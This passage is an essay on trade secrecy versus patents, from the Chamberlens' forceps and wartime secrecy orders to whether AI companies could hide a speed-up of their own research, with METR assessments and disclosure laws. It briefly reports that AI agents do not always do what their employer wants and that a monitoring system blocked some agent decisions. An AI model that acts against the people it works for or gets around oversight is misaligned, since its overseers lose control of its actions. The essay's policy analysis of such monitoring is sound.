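Suppose an invention earns the same profit every year for as long as nobody else can use it. Let r be the rate at which the firm discounts future profits, h the chance each year that the secret gets out, and T the length of a patent. Rivals can often design around a patent, so let s be the share of the profit that it really protects. Secrecy is worth more when

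1 / (r + h) > s × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

With a discount rate of 5 percent and a perfect 20-year patent, the right-hand side is 12.6 years' profit. The firm should then choose secrecy only if the chance of exposure is below 2.9 percent a year, meaning the secret would last at least 34 years on average. If the patent protects only half the profit, the firm can accept a chance of exposure of up to 10.8 percent a year, at which the secret would last a little over nine years on average.

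A process inside a factory has a low h, because customers see only what comes out. An AI company that sells access to a model without publishing its training methods is in a similar position. A mechanical product has a high h, because a competitor can buy one and take it apart. Weak courts lower s. The formula also assumes that the invention stays useful forever. If it will be obsolete in ten years, a good patent covers its whole useful life, and secrecy adds no extra years of protection.

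### The Chamberlens' forceps

The Chamberlens, a family of Huguenot surgeons and physicians in England, kept the obstetric forceps secret for about a century. Peter Chamberlen the elder probably devised them in the early 1600s. The attendant slides in two curved metal blades separately, one on each side of the baby's head, then joins them and pulls. Before the forceps, a surgeon called to an obstructed birth usually pulled the baby out with hooks, which killed it if it was still alive and often injured the mother.

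Any competent smith who saw the forceps could have copied them, so the family never sold the instrument and instead charged for deliveries. According to traditional accounts, which may be exaggerated, they carried the forceps in a huge gilded chest, blindfolded the mother and kept her relatives out of the room.

In 1670 Peter's great-nephew Hugh went to Paris and offered the secret for sale, reportedly for 10,000 écus. François Mauriceau, the city's leading obstetrician, tested him on a woman whose pelvis was so badly deformed that he considered delivery impossible. Hugh failed after about three hours, the woman died soon afterwards, and he went home without a sale. He had run into a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow later made famous. Buyers cannot judge what a secret is worth until they know it, and then they no longer need to pay. A patent avoids this problem because its holder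 can show the invention to anyone.

Hugh then translated Mauriceau's textbook into English. In the preface he claimed that his family could deliver such babies without hooks, and apologized for not explaining the method, saying that his father and brothers made their living from it. Learning that it was possible seems to have helped other practitioners very little, perhaps because his failure in Paris made the claim easy to disbelieve.

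In the 1690s Hugh Chamberlen apparently sold a secret to practitioners in Amsterdam, who guarded it and resold it for decades. When two buyers published it in 1753, the secret was a single lever. Some later suspected that he had sold the Dutch only half of the obstetric forceps.

Around 1720 Jean Palfyn, a surgeon from Ghent, showed the Paris Academy of Sciences forceps of his own design. Their blades did not lock together, so they worked less well than the Chamberlens' forceps. Hugh Chamberlen's son, the last of the family to practice, died in 1728. By then some other English practitioners also had forceps, and Edmund Chapman, who practiced in Essex, described their use in print in 1733.

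Open publication brought improvements quite quickly. The Chamberlens' forceps curved to fit the baby's head but not the mother's pelvis. By the early 1750s, André Levret in Paris and William Smellie in London had both added a pelvic curve, and Smellie was teaching the technique to hundreds of students. In 1813 the Chamberlens' instruments were found under a floor in an Essex house where the family had lived, and none had the pelvic curve.

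Nobody can say how many people died because of the delay. England had roughly 150,000 births a year in the seventeenth century. If the forceps could have saved one more child in every thousand births, a century of secrecy led to the deaths of 15,000 children in England alone, as well as some mothers. That rate is invented, and it may well be too high, because forceps were dangerous in unskilled hands, most women gave birth far from any surgeon, and training enough people would have taken decades. Even a much smaller number of deaths would far outweigh the income that the secret brought one family.

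A patent would have been a poor deal for the Chamberlens. From 1624 English law allowed patents of 14 years, so one granted that year would have expired in 1638, almost a century before Chapman's book. It would also have been hard to enforce, since other surgeons could have used copies in private. Parliament could have bought the secret and published it. In 1739 it paid £5,000 to publish Joanna Stephens's remedy for bladder stones, although the remedy did not work.

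### What inventors chose at the world's fairs

Patent records cannot show how many inventors chose secrecy, so the economist Petra Moser used the catalogs of world's fairs, which listed inventions with and without patents. *Innovation without Patents* (Moser 2012) covers more than 8,000 British and American exhibits from fairs between 1851 and 1915. Of the British exhibits in 1851, 89 percent had no patent. Whether inventors chose to patent depended heavily on their industry and little on the differences between British and American patent law.

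Secrecy became less valuable in the chemical industry as chemical analysis improved. In 1851 a rival could rarely tell from a sample of dye how its maker had produced it. Analysis got better over the following decades, helped by Mendeleev's periodic table of 1869. Among American exhibits, patenting rose sharply for chemicals but changed little for machinery, which had always been easy to take apart.

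| Fair | Chemical exhibits with a patent | Manufacturing machinery with a patent |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 | 0% of 32 | 43.8% of 32 |
| 1876 | 3.6% of 139 | 44.0% of 468 |
| 1893 | 19.0% of 63 | 49.4% of 358 |
| 1915 | 18.9% of 90 | 47.1% of 34 |

Between 1876 and 1893, the share of exhibits with patents rose by 15.4 percentage points in chemicals and 5.4 in machinery, so about 10 points of the rise were specific to chemicals. The chemical figures are based on small counts, with only 5 patented exhibits in 1876 and 12 in 1893.

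*Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017) points out another weakness. The periodic table made it easier to copy a rival's chemical, but also to describe a new one precisely enough to patent it. Chemists might therefore have patented more even if their secrets had stayed as safe as before. This is a good objection, and the exhibition figures are not enough to show whether it is right.

Patenting also seems to have helped chemical knowledge spread. Moser (2011), in *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?*, found that American chemical invention became less geographically concentrated after inventors began to patent more, and that changes in where firms made chemicals did not explain this. Before then, a chemist probably had to work near other chemists to learn what they knew.

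The choice between patents and secrecy may have influenced what people invented. At the world's fairs of 1851 and 1876, exhibitors from countries without patent laws concentrated in fields where secrecy worked well, such as food processing and scientific instruments.

More patents do not always mean more invention. Prussia annexed several German states after its victory over Austria in 1866 and replaced their patent laws with its own, which made patents harder to get. Donges and Selgert (2022) found that new patents in these territories fell significantly, while the number of exhibits they sent to world's fairs rose. They argue that knowledge spread more freely because firms could no longer use patents to keep competitors out. Exhibits may also have increased because inventors who could not get a patent had more reason to advertise at a fair.

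These studies probably undercount secrets, because an inventor with a better way of running a furnace, unlike one with a better machine, had little to display and good reason not to exhibit. But the 89 percent of exhibits without patents were not all secret. Some exhibitors let anyone copy their designs, and others had made improvements too small to be worth the patent fee.

### What managers say about secrecy

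Economists have also asked firms how well different methods protect their inventions. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. The managers rated several methods on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reported a 1994 survey in which 1,478 American industrial laboratories gave the share of their inventions for which each method had worked.

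| | Levin and colleagues, processes | Levin and colleagues, products | Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, processes | Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 3.52 | 4.33 | 23% | 35% |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 | 38% | 53% |
| Sales and service | 4.55 | 5.59 | 31% | 43% |

In the earlier survey, firms rated secrecy above patents for protecting processes but not products. Secrecy is difficult and undesirable for a new product because firms want to advertise and sell it. By 1994, however, firms rated secrecy above patents for products as well. The two surveys used different scales, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but the change in ranking is striking. Firms may have learned to hide more of their work on a product before launching it.

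Lead time, meaning a head start over competitors, scored better than patents in both surveys. Managers in the earlier survey who rated secrecy highly for processes also tended to rate lead time highly. This makes sense because a firm that hides its work for a year gains a year's head start even if the secret then comes out.

Patents were most effective in chemicals and drugs. Levin and colleagues suggest this is because a court can easily tell whether a rival's molecule is identical to a patented one, but not whether two complicated machines work in substantially the same way. The drug industry was the only heavily sampled one in which most managers thought product patents more effective than every other method. Firms in other industries also patented for other reasons. Some used patents to measure their researchers' performance, and others needed patents they could license because certain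 developing countries required licensing as a condition of entry.

*Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) uses census surveys from 2008 to 2015, which cover a much wider range of American firms. About 95 percent of firms considered ordinary patents unimportant, and firms rated trade secrets well above patents. But most of these firms do no research. Fewer than 2 percent of companies patent anything, and those companies pay for more than 90 percent of private research and development. Large firms also rated every kind of protection more highly than small firms, so a firm with valuable trade secrets usually has patents too.

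All these surveys record opinions, and a manager may think a secret is well protected when a competitor has copied it unnoticed. The 1987 survey also left out firms without publicly traded shares, so it missed most start-ups, whose most valuable asset can be a patent.

### Does protecting secrets encourage invention?

Stronger legal protection for trade secrets might make firms invest more in research, because they could expect to keep the results. It might also lead them to publish less, which would leave others with less to build on. American states have strengthened their trade-secret laws at different times, so economists can compare inventors in states that changed the law with inventors elsewhere.

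One such change was the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a court keep an employee from joining a competitor if the employee could hardly do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. In states that adopted it, inventors' patenting got worse relative to inventors in unaffected states. The data did not support the obvious explanation, that people stopped moving between firms and combining ideas from each. Firms may have hidden inventions they would otherwise have patented. Researchers who could no longer change jobs easily may also have had less reason to build up a public record.

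If firms merely hid more of their inventions, the fall in patents overstates any fall in invention, but if researchers tried less hard, society lost inventions. It is hard to tell these explanations apart by counting patents, because stronger secrecy also makes inventions harder to count.

### The American secrecy orders of the Second World War

During World War II, the US government ordered thousands of inventors to keep their inventions secret. From July 1940 it could issue these orders to patent applicants and withhold their patents for as long as necessary. Anyone who disobeyed risked losing the patent and, from 1941, two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors could offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later, but they could not appeal.

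Officials issued about 11,200 of these secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. Any one of four reviewing agencies could have an application made secret, but all four had to agree to release it, so few orders ended early. After Japan surrendered, the Patent Office cancelled nearly all the orders at once, effective 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions.

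In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used the orders to measure how much secrecy hinders other inventors. He could not just compare secret patents with open ones, because officials had chosen the important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same kind and year, so a direct comparison would make secrecy appear to help innovation.

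Gross instead used the fact that most secrecy orders ended at the same time. An inventor who applied in 1940 could be silenced for five years, and one who applied in mid-1945 for only a few months. He compared the secret patents from each year with open patents from the same year and technical class, and tracked how the gap changed from 1940 to 1945. If secrecy harms later invention, the early secret patents should do worse relative to open patents than the late ones.

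At least for firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for ordinary differences between years. They also received about 1.65 times as many citations. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, so the importance of the inventions probably doesn't explain the difference.

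The citations came mainly from patent examiners, who listed earlier inventions similar to the new one, so they measure whether others later invented in the same area, not whether anyone had read the original patent. The gap appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Gross concludes that the orders prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people forget the original ideas permanently.

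He found no loss for inventions by government research contractors, who could get permission to share secret work with trusted people, especially military suppliers. This suggests that much of the harm comes from keeping an invention away from people who could build on it, and that a secret community can avoid some of that harm if it is large enough and its members can talk to each other.

Secrecy orders also changed what firms patented after the war. For every ten percentage points of a firm's wartime applications in a field that the government made secret, the firm was about 2.7 points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–1950. The drop was 4 points for firms without research contracts and 6.7 for small firms. The effect was still visible in the late 1950s. Some of these firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead. Gross thinks many changed or reduced their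 research, because small firms reacted most, and Png had found that small firms are less likely than large ones to switch between patents and secrecy.

To see whether the orders kept inventions off the market, Gross searched the catalogs of Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. Customers may have lost little if another product did the same job. We also can't tell from one company's catalogs how common such delays were.

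Gross tested whether the orders kept knowledge from spreading by tracing 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in published patents and books than other new words. Then they suddenly became more common. He reasonably concludes that the policy kept sensitive technology out of public view. But other wartime security rules covered many of the same subjects and ended at about the same time, so the patent orders can't be credited with the whole effect. A word count also doesn't measure what spies such as Klaus Fuchs passed on.

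The total damage to American invention may have been modest. The fields with the most secrecy orders, such as radar and synthetic rubber, grew quickly both before and after the war, though nobody knows how they would have grown without the orders. Wartime secrecy was probably worth the damage for radar and cryptography, but it is harder to defend for ordinary commercial inventions that officials kept secret as a precaution.

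### Secrecy orders in peacetime

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the system of patent secrecy orders permanent. Each order now lasts a year unless the agency that requested it renews it, and inventors can appeal. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2020), in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, matched patents that had been secret under the Act with similar ones that had not. Like Gross, they found much less follow-on invention for the secret patents. Matching is a weaker method than Gross's because officials may have known something about an invention that is not in the data. The result still matters because inventors in the period studied were not also coping with a world war.

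In 2012 the Patent Office asked for public comments on whether to extend secrecy orders to inventions that were important to the economy but not to defense, to stop foreign competitors from copying them. Industry and lawyers' groups objected that American inventors would also lose access to the information and that some firms would avoid the patent system altogether. Officials had raised similar concerns in August 1945, when they discussed keeping the wartime orders in peacetime, and Gross's results suggest that those concerns were justified.

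### Ironmasters who shared their designs

Some competing firms have chosen to share technical improvements with each other. The economic historian Robert Allen described the best-known case in *Collective Invention* (1983). Between the 1850s and the 1870s, ironmasters in the Cleveland district of northeast England made their blast furnaces taller, from about 50 feet to 80 or more, and raised the temperature of the air they blew in from about 600°F to 1,400°F. Both changes saved fuel. Firms that built a new furnace shared its design and performance with others, in conversation and in papers to engineering societies. The next firm to build could then use that information to make further small improvements.

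Sharing gave each firm far more experience to learn from. A firm that built a furnace every five years would have two results after a decade. If ten such firms shared their results, each would have twenty.

Allen gives several reasons why firms shared their own results instead of just reading their rivals' papers. The same consulting engineers worked for different firms, so hiding a design would have been expensive. Engineers wanted to build reputations by sharing their work, and owners sometimes let them. Many owners also had local iron ore, which became more valuable when anyone in the district learned to smelt it more cheaply.

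Mine managers in Cornwall also shared information about the steam engines they used to pump out water. James Watt's patent had restricted improvements to the engines until it expired in 1800. From 1811 the managers published a monthly report comparing the engines' fuel efficiency, which roughly tripled over the next three decades. Many investors owned shares in several mines, so they gained when a good design spread.

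Allen's ironmasters had to build furnaces anyway, so each experiment cost them little. A drug company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a new molecule cannot give it away and expect to recover the money. Collective invention works best when progress comes in small steps and a firm loses few customers when a rival succeeds. The semiconductor industry came fairly close to these conditions in the 1950s and 1960s. Levin and colleagues argue that it advanced so fast partly because firms could build on each other's work, and that strong protection might have made this impossible. The Chamberlens were at the other extreme, because they might lose a fee for every mother another surgeon could deliver safely.

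## Could an AI company hide a speed-up of its own research?

Some AI companies now publish figures about their own operations, as the Cleveland ironmasters did. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. In November an outside group that had seen Anthropic's internal data estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The public therefore knows that research at one leading company has probably sped up, but it has to take much of the explanation on trust because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version.

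### What outsiders could see in late 2026

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic rated its research on a six-level scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at AL5 it works with no human involvement. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's research was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. The company based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't check. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

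The share of work that AI leads is not the same as the speed-up. Suppose AI makes a share f of the work go s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. Then research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Even if Claude did its 26 percent instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But if AI made 90 percent of the work go 2.25 times as fast, with people still closely involved, the pace would double. Both calculations treat each share as a share of the time people would have needed. An outsider who knows only the 26 percent figure can't tell whether research has sped up a little or a lot.

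OpenAI made a similar claim in September, when it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The manuscripts are better evidence in one respect, because mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the model that wrote it, and many of them came with proofs that a computer can verify. They show that OpenAI had a very capable private model, but not how much it was speeding up AI research.

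The newest and best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI systems. The newsletter thezvi quotes its findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it.

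METR based this partly on an index that combines many tests. Since October 2025, scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said that AI was mainly helping people rather than working alone, which fits the arithmetic above.

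These numbers cover only Anthropic, which supplied the data and designed the version of the index that METR used. METR reached its own conclusions, however, and had criticized Anthropic before. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

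The November assessment has the same problem. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended them in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He also promised a report of Anthropic's own analysis. His argument is reasonable, but it also protects the company's trade secrets. Anthropic has in effect disclosed that the speed-up exists and roughly how large it is, while hiding the method.

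### How long do new capabilities stay secret?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. He predicted that a company would try to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) secret for longer than that. He uses "AGI" to mean a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive job.

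Outsiders rarely know when a capability first appeared, so they can only calculate a minimum gap. Three cases from 2026 are:

- METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March and published the result on 8 May, at least five weeks later.
- On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" level of capability. It began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days later.
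- Anthropic's August risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. On 5 November, 113 days later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

None of these cases contradicts Kokotajlo's guess, but only the July case reaches three months by itself, and there the public was waiting for an outside opinion rather than an announcement. OpenAI announced Astra's worrying capability before it released the model. The guess is plausible, but nobody outside the companies has the dates to test it properly.

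If a company always releases its models a fixed time after building them, say four months, outsiders will see any acceleration four months late. To make a doubled pace look normal, the company would have to lengthen the delay by half a month every month. After a year, its best private model would be six months further ahead of its best public one than before, and at the doubled pace those six months would contain a year of progress at the old rate. The company would be holding back products it could sell, and a competitor might release something better in the meantime.

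Anthropic's data suggest that a milder version of this can happen without any plan to deceive. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at the public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. That argument no longer held once the chart included the unreleased models.

### Could a company keep the secret if it tried?

An AI company would have strong motives to hide a speed-up. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research give commercial reasons, and Kokotajlo thinks the leaders of a company that had automated its research would also fear a public backlash and a government that might slow them down or close them. But a company also has reasons to boast, so outsiders have to watch for exaggeration as well as concealment. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security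 and Emerging Technology (CSET), that companies may release information selectively to attract investment. Anthropic published its 26 percent figure in a year when it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market.

Few people might need to know about a speed-up. Kokotajlo expects that only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know what the newest systems could do, and that a few dozen people would have to judge whether those systems were safe. By Grimes's formula, a group that small could easily keep a secret for a year. In 2026, though, far more people could have noticed a speed-up. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and AI was doing large portions of nearly all its research. Its researchers would almost certainly have noticed if their work was going twice as fast. A small group could more easily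 hide a single new model, or the results that showed how good it was.

Some people also argue that AI workers would leak less than human ones. Nobody has tested this on a secret project, and AI agents do not always do what their employer wants. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its agents, according to Mint. That is over 20,000 decisions, although many may have been harmless.

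Satellite photographs of a company's data centers can't show whether the computers are serving customers or doing research, just as photographs of the Soviet institutes couldn't show what was in the fermenters. People who doubt that a company could hide a speed-up often start with its data centers, because the largest use as much electricity as a city and are clearly visible in such photographs. But the photographs would have been a poor guide to Anthropic's acceleration, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused it.

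A company also needs money, and it is hard to raise billions of dollars for a product that nobody has seen. It could sell its older models while keeping the best one for its own research. It could also show investors some of its results in confidence, though each investor it told would add to the risk of a leak. These methods would work better for a few months than for several years, because competitors would be improving the products they sold.

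The need to recruit also discourages secrecy, because talented researchers want to join a company that is visibly succeeding, and a secretive one might lose them to its rivals. If AI does more of the research, the company will need fewer new people, so this pressure would weaken at about the time outsiders needed it most. Toner and colleagues warn that a rapid change could also be slow to show up in hiring figures, because a company might sideline its human researchers before it changed whom it hired or fired.

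Employees who object are a more serious threat to the secret. They understand the work, and some of them joined because they were worried about the dangers of AI. But an insider without documents may get nowhere, as several people found before Edward Snowden. If a researcher announced that AI was now doing the research, outsiders would struggle to distinguish them from the many people who exaggerate what AI can do. Kokotajlo adds that a company might tell the White House its secret, so that the president would regard anyone who spoke out as a traitor. That is speculation, and it depends a great deal on the president.

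Foreign spies might also find out. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to learn of a speed-up whether or not the American public does, and compares this to the Manhattan Project, when officials hid the bomb from Congress but failed to hide it from Moscow. He therefore argues against secrecy, because it would do more to keep the public uninformed than to hold back a rival. Even if spies did learn the secret, it might still not become public, since a government that had stolen it would have little reason to announce it.

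A determined company could probably hide a new model for several months and its research methods for longer. Hiding a doubling of its overall research pace for more than a year would be much harder, unless it was willing to fall behind in public and could keep its researchers quiet.

### What can anyone measure?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do, cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring that takes evidence from inside the companies. In July 2025, a CSET workshop of people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society considered what sort of evidence would help.

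Benchmarks can give early warning, because a model has to be able to do a task before a company can rely on it. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research on a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting a strategy for a whole research program. They knew of several benchmarks for engineering and a few for experiments, but none for ideas or strategy. Realistic tests of ideas and strategy would need a company's own code, data and records of past experiments, which it normally keeps private.

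Information from inside a company reflects what is really happening, but it usually arrives later. The workshop's suggestions included:

- how long the company's best internal model has been ahead of its best public one
- how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI rather than by people
- how large and complicated the tasks are that researchers hand over to AI, and how often a person has to step in
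- how much computing power the company needs to reach a fixed level of performance, which falls as its methods improve.

The last of these is the most direct measure of progress, and the workshop rated it both especially valuable and feasible to collect. It gave researchers' own impressions the same rating, which seems generous. Toner and colleagues themselves cite a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down in some cases, and METR criticized Anthropic's survey partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

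*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also proposes measuring the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labor, and whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety work. Anthropic has published one figure relevant to that comparison. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. Anthropic warned that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people.

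Even complete data might not settle how far the acceleration will go. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence against their view. If AI automates more tasks every year, those who expect rapid progress see a process that will soon speed itself up. Those who expect a plateau reply that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and will get stuck on the rest. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, which favors the expectation of rapid progress. But METR said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details.

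Stix and colleagues found a "significant information gap" about how companies use their best systems internally. They propose that a company describe a system's abilities, test results and safeguards in writing before the company's staff start using it, and share the description with selected employees and government agencies. Officials would get the information earlier than they would from a report published at release, and competitors would not see it, but the public would still have to trust the officials.

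### What the law requires

Two laws and a voluntary European code partly address this problem, but none requires a company to tell the public how fast its research is going. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and Europe, and found that "deploy" could usually cover use inside the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), by contrast, defines deploying a model as making it available to somebody else, and deals with internal use separately.

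California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models, such as a model getting around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The state's public records law does not cover these summaries. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. A company that doubled the speed of its research and judged that this created no such risk would not have to publish the speed-up.

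The act also bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This improves on most whistleblower laws, which, as Toner and colleagues note, center on illegal conduct. But SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not cover talking to journalists. It would not protect an engineer who simply thought the public should know that AI was now doing the research.

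New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Faster research is not a safety incident, so a company could speed up its research a great deal without having to report it under that rule.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess the most serious risks of their models and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They are also expected not to retaliate against workers who take well-founded safety concerns to the authorities. Because the report isn't due until the model goes on the market, a company can use the model internally for months before reporting on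 it. Toner and colleagues add that the AI Act may not apply at all to internal use outside the EU, and the leading American companies do most of their research in the United States.

Mandatory reporting could leave officials knowing less. Some of the workshop's participants with government experience said that AI companies were already willing to share information with officials informally. A strict legal duty might lead companies to have lawyers check everything first. This is a reasonable concern when drafting a law, but informal sharing doesn't inform the public, and companies can stop it whenever they choose.

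### The pledges on embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would offer similar access. Six days after Amodei's promise, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first arrangement, with a consulting firm. The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that evaluators will also monitor figures such as the share of research that Claude leads.

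Evaluators with that much access would make it much harder to hide a speed-up from everyone outside the company. METR needed months of work and special permission to estimate Anthropic's pace once, while evaluators on site every day could follow it continuously. They could also see whether the company was holding back its best models for longer than before.

Their independence is less certain. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Anthropic was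 also talking to METR, which would fund its own work. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

No one had settled what the evaluators could tell the public, either. Anthropic said in September that there were no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. If a company can redact their findings as Anthropic redacted METR's, the public may learn that research has sped up without being able to judge why, or whether the speed-up will continue. METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its own conclusions depended on the cut material. Embedded evaluators should have that right in writing before they start, because a company that wanted to hide a speed-up would have a reason to refuse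 it later.

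## Where do the historical cases mislead about AI?

An AI company that concealed a speed-up would be hiding its rate of progress, whereas the famous historical secrets were mostly objects, such as a bomb or an aircraft, or single facts, such as the Allies' ability to read Enigma. A rate of progress is discovered in different ways, may need hiding for only a few months, and has a different value to a thief. Some of the best-known cases are therefore poor guides to AI, and a few less dramatic ones are better.

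### Companies already say that AI speeds up their research

Before Hiroshima, a government funding an atomic bomb project could not know whether it would get anything for its money. Ord compares this to an auction in which even the losing bidders have to pay. The bombing removed much of that uncertainty, and the Soviet Union expanded its program at once.

There is no comparable revelation left to make about AI, because leading companies already claim that it does part of their research. Flerov, who inferred a secret bomb project from missing physics articles, is a weak guide for the same reason. If an AI company stopped publishing, its competitors would learn little, since they already assume that it is automating whatever it can.

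People can still be wrong about the size of the effect. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. A manager who thinks AI will make research 15 percent faster has much less reason to reorganize a laboratory around it than one who thinks it will double the pace. So Goldschmidt's view of the Smyth Report, that knowing which approaches work helps enormously, still applies. Anthropic's competitors learned from METR's assessment that relying heavily on AI is worthwhile, but not which uses of it help most.

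### A pace is easier to blur than a bomb

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the report, which METR read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

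The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because of Anthropic's own rules. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development, by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was hardly a lie, but it left out the company's uncertainty.

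Nobody could have understated the atomic bomb in this way. The size of the American nuclear stockpile, which was kept secret after 1945, is a closer parallel.

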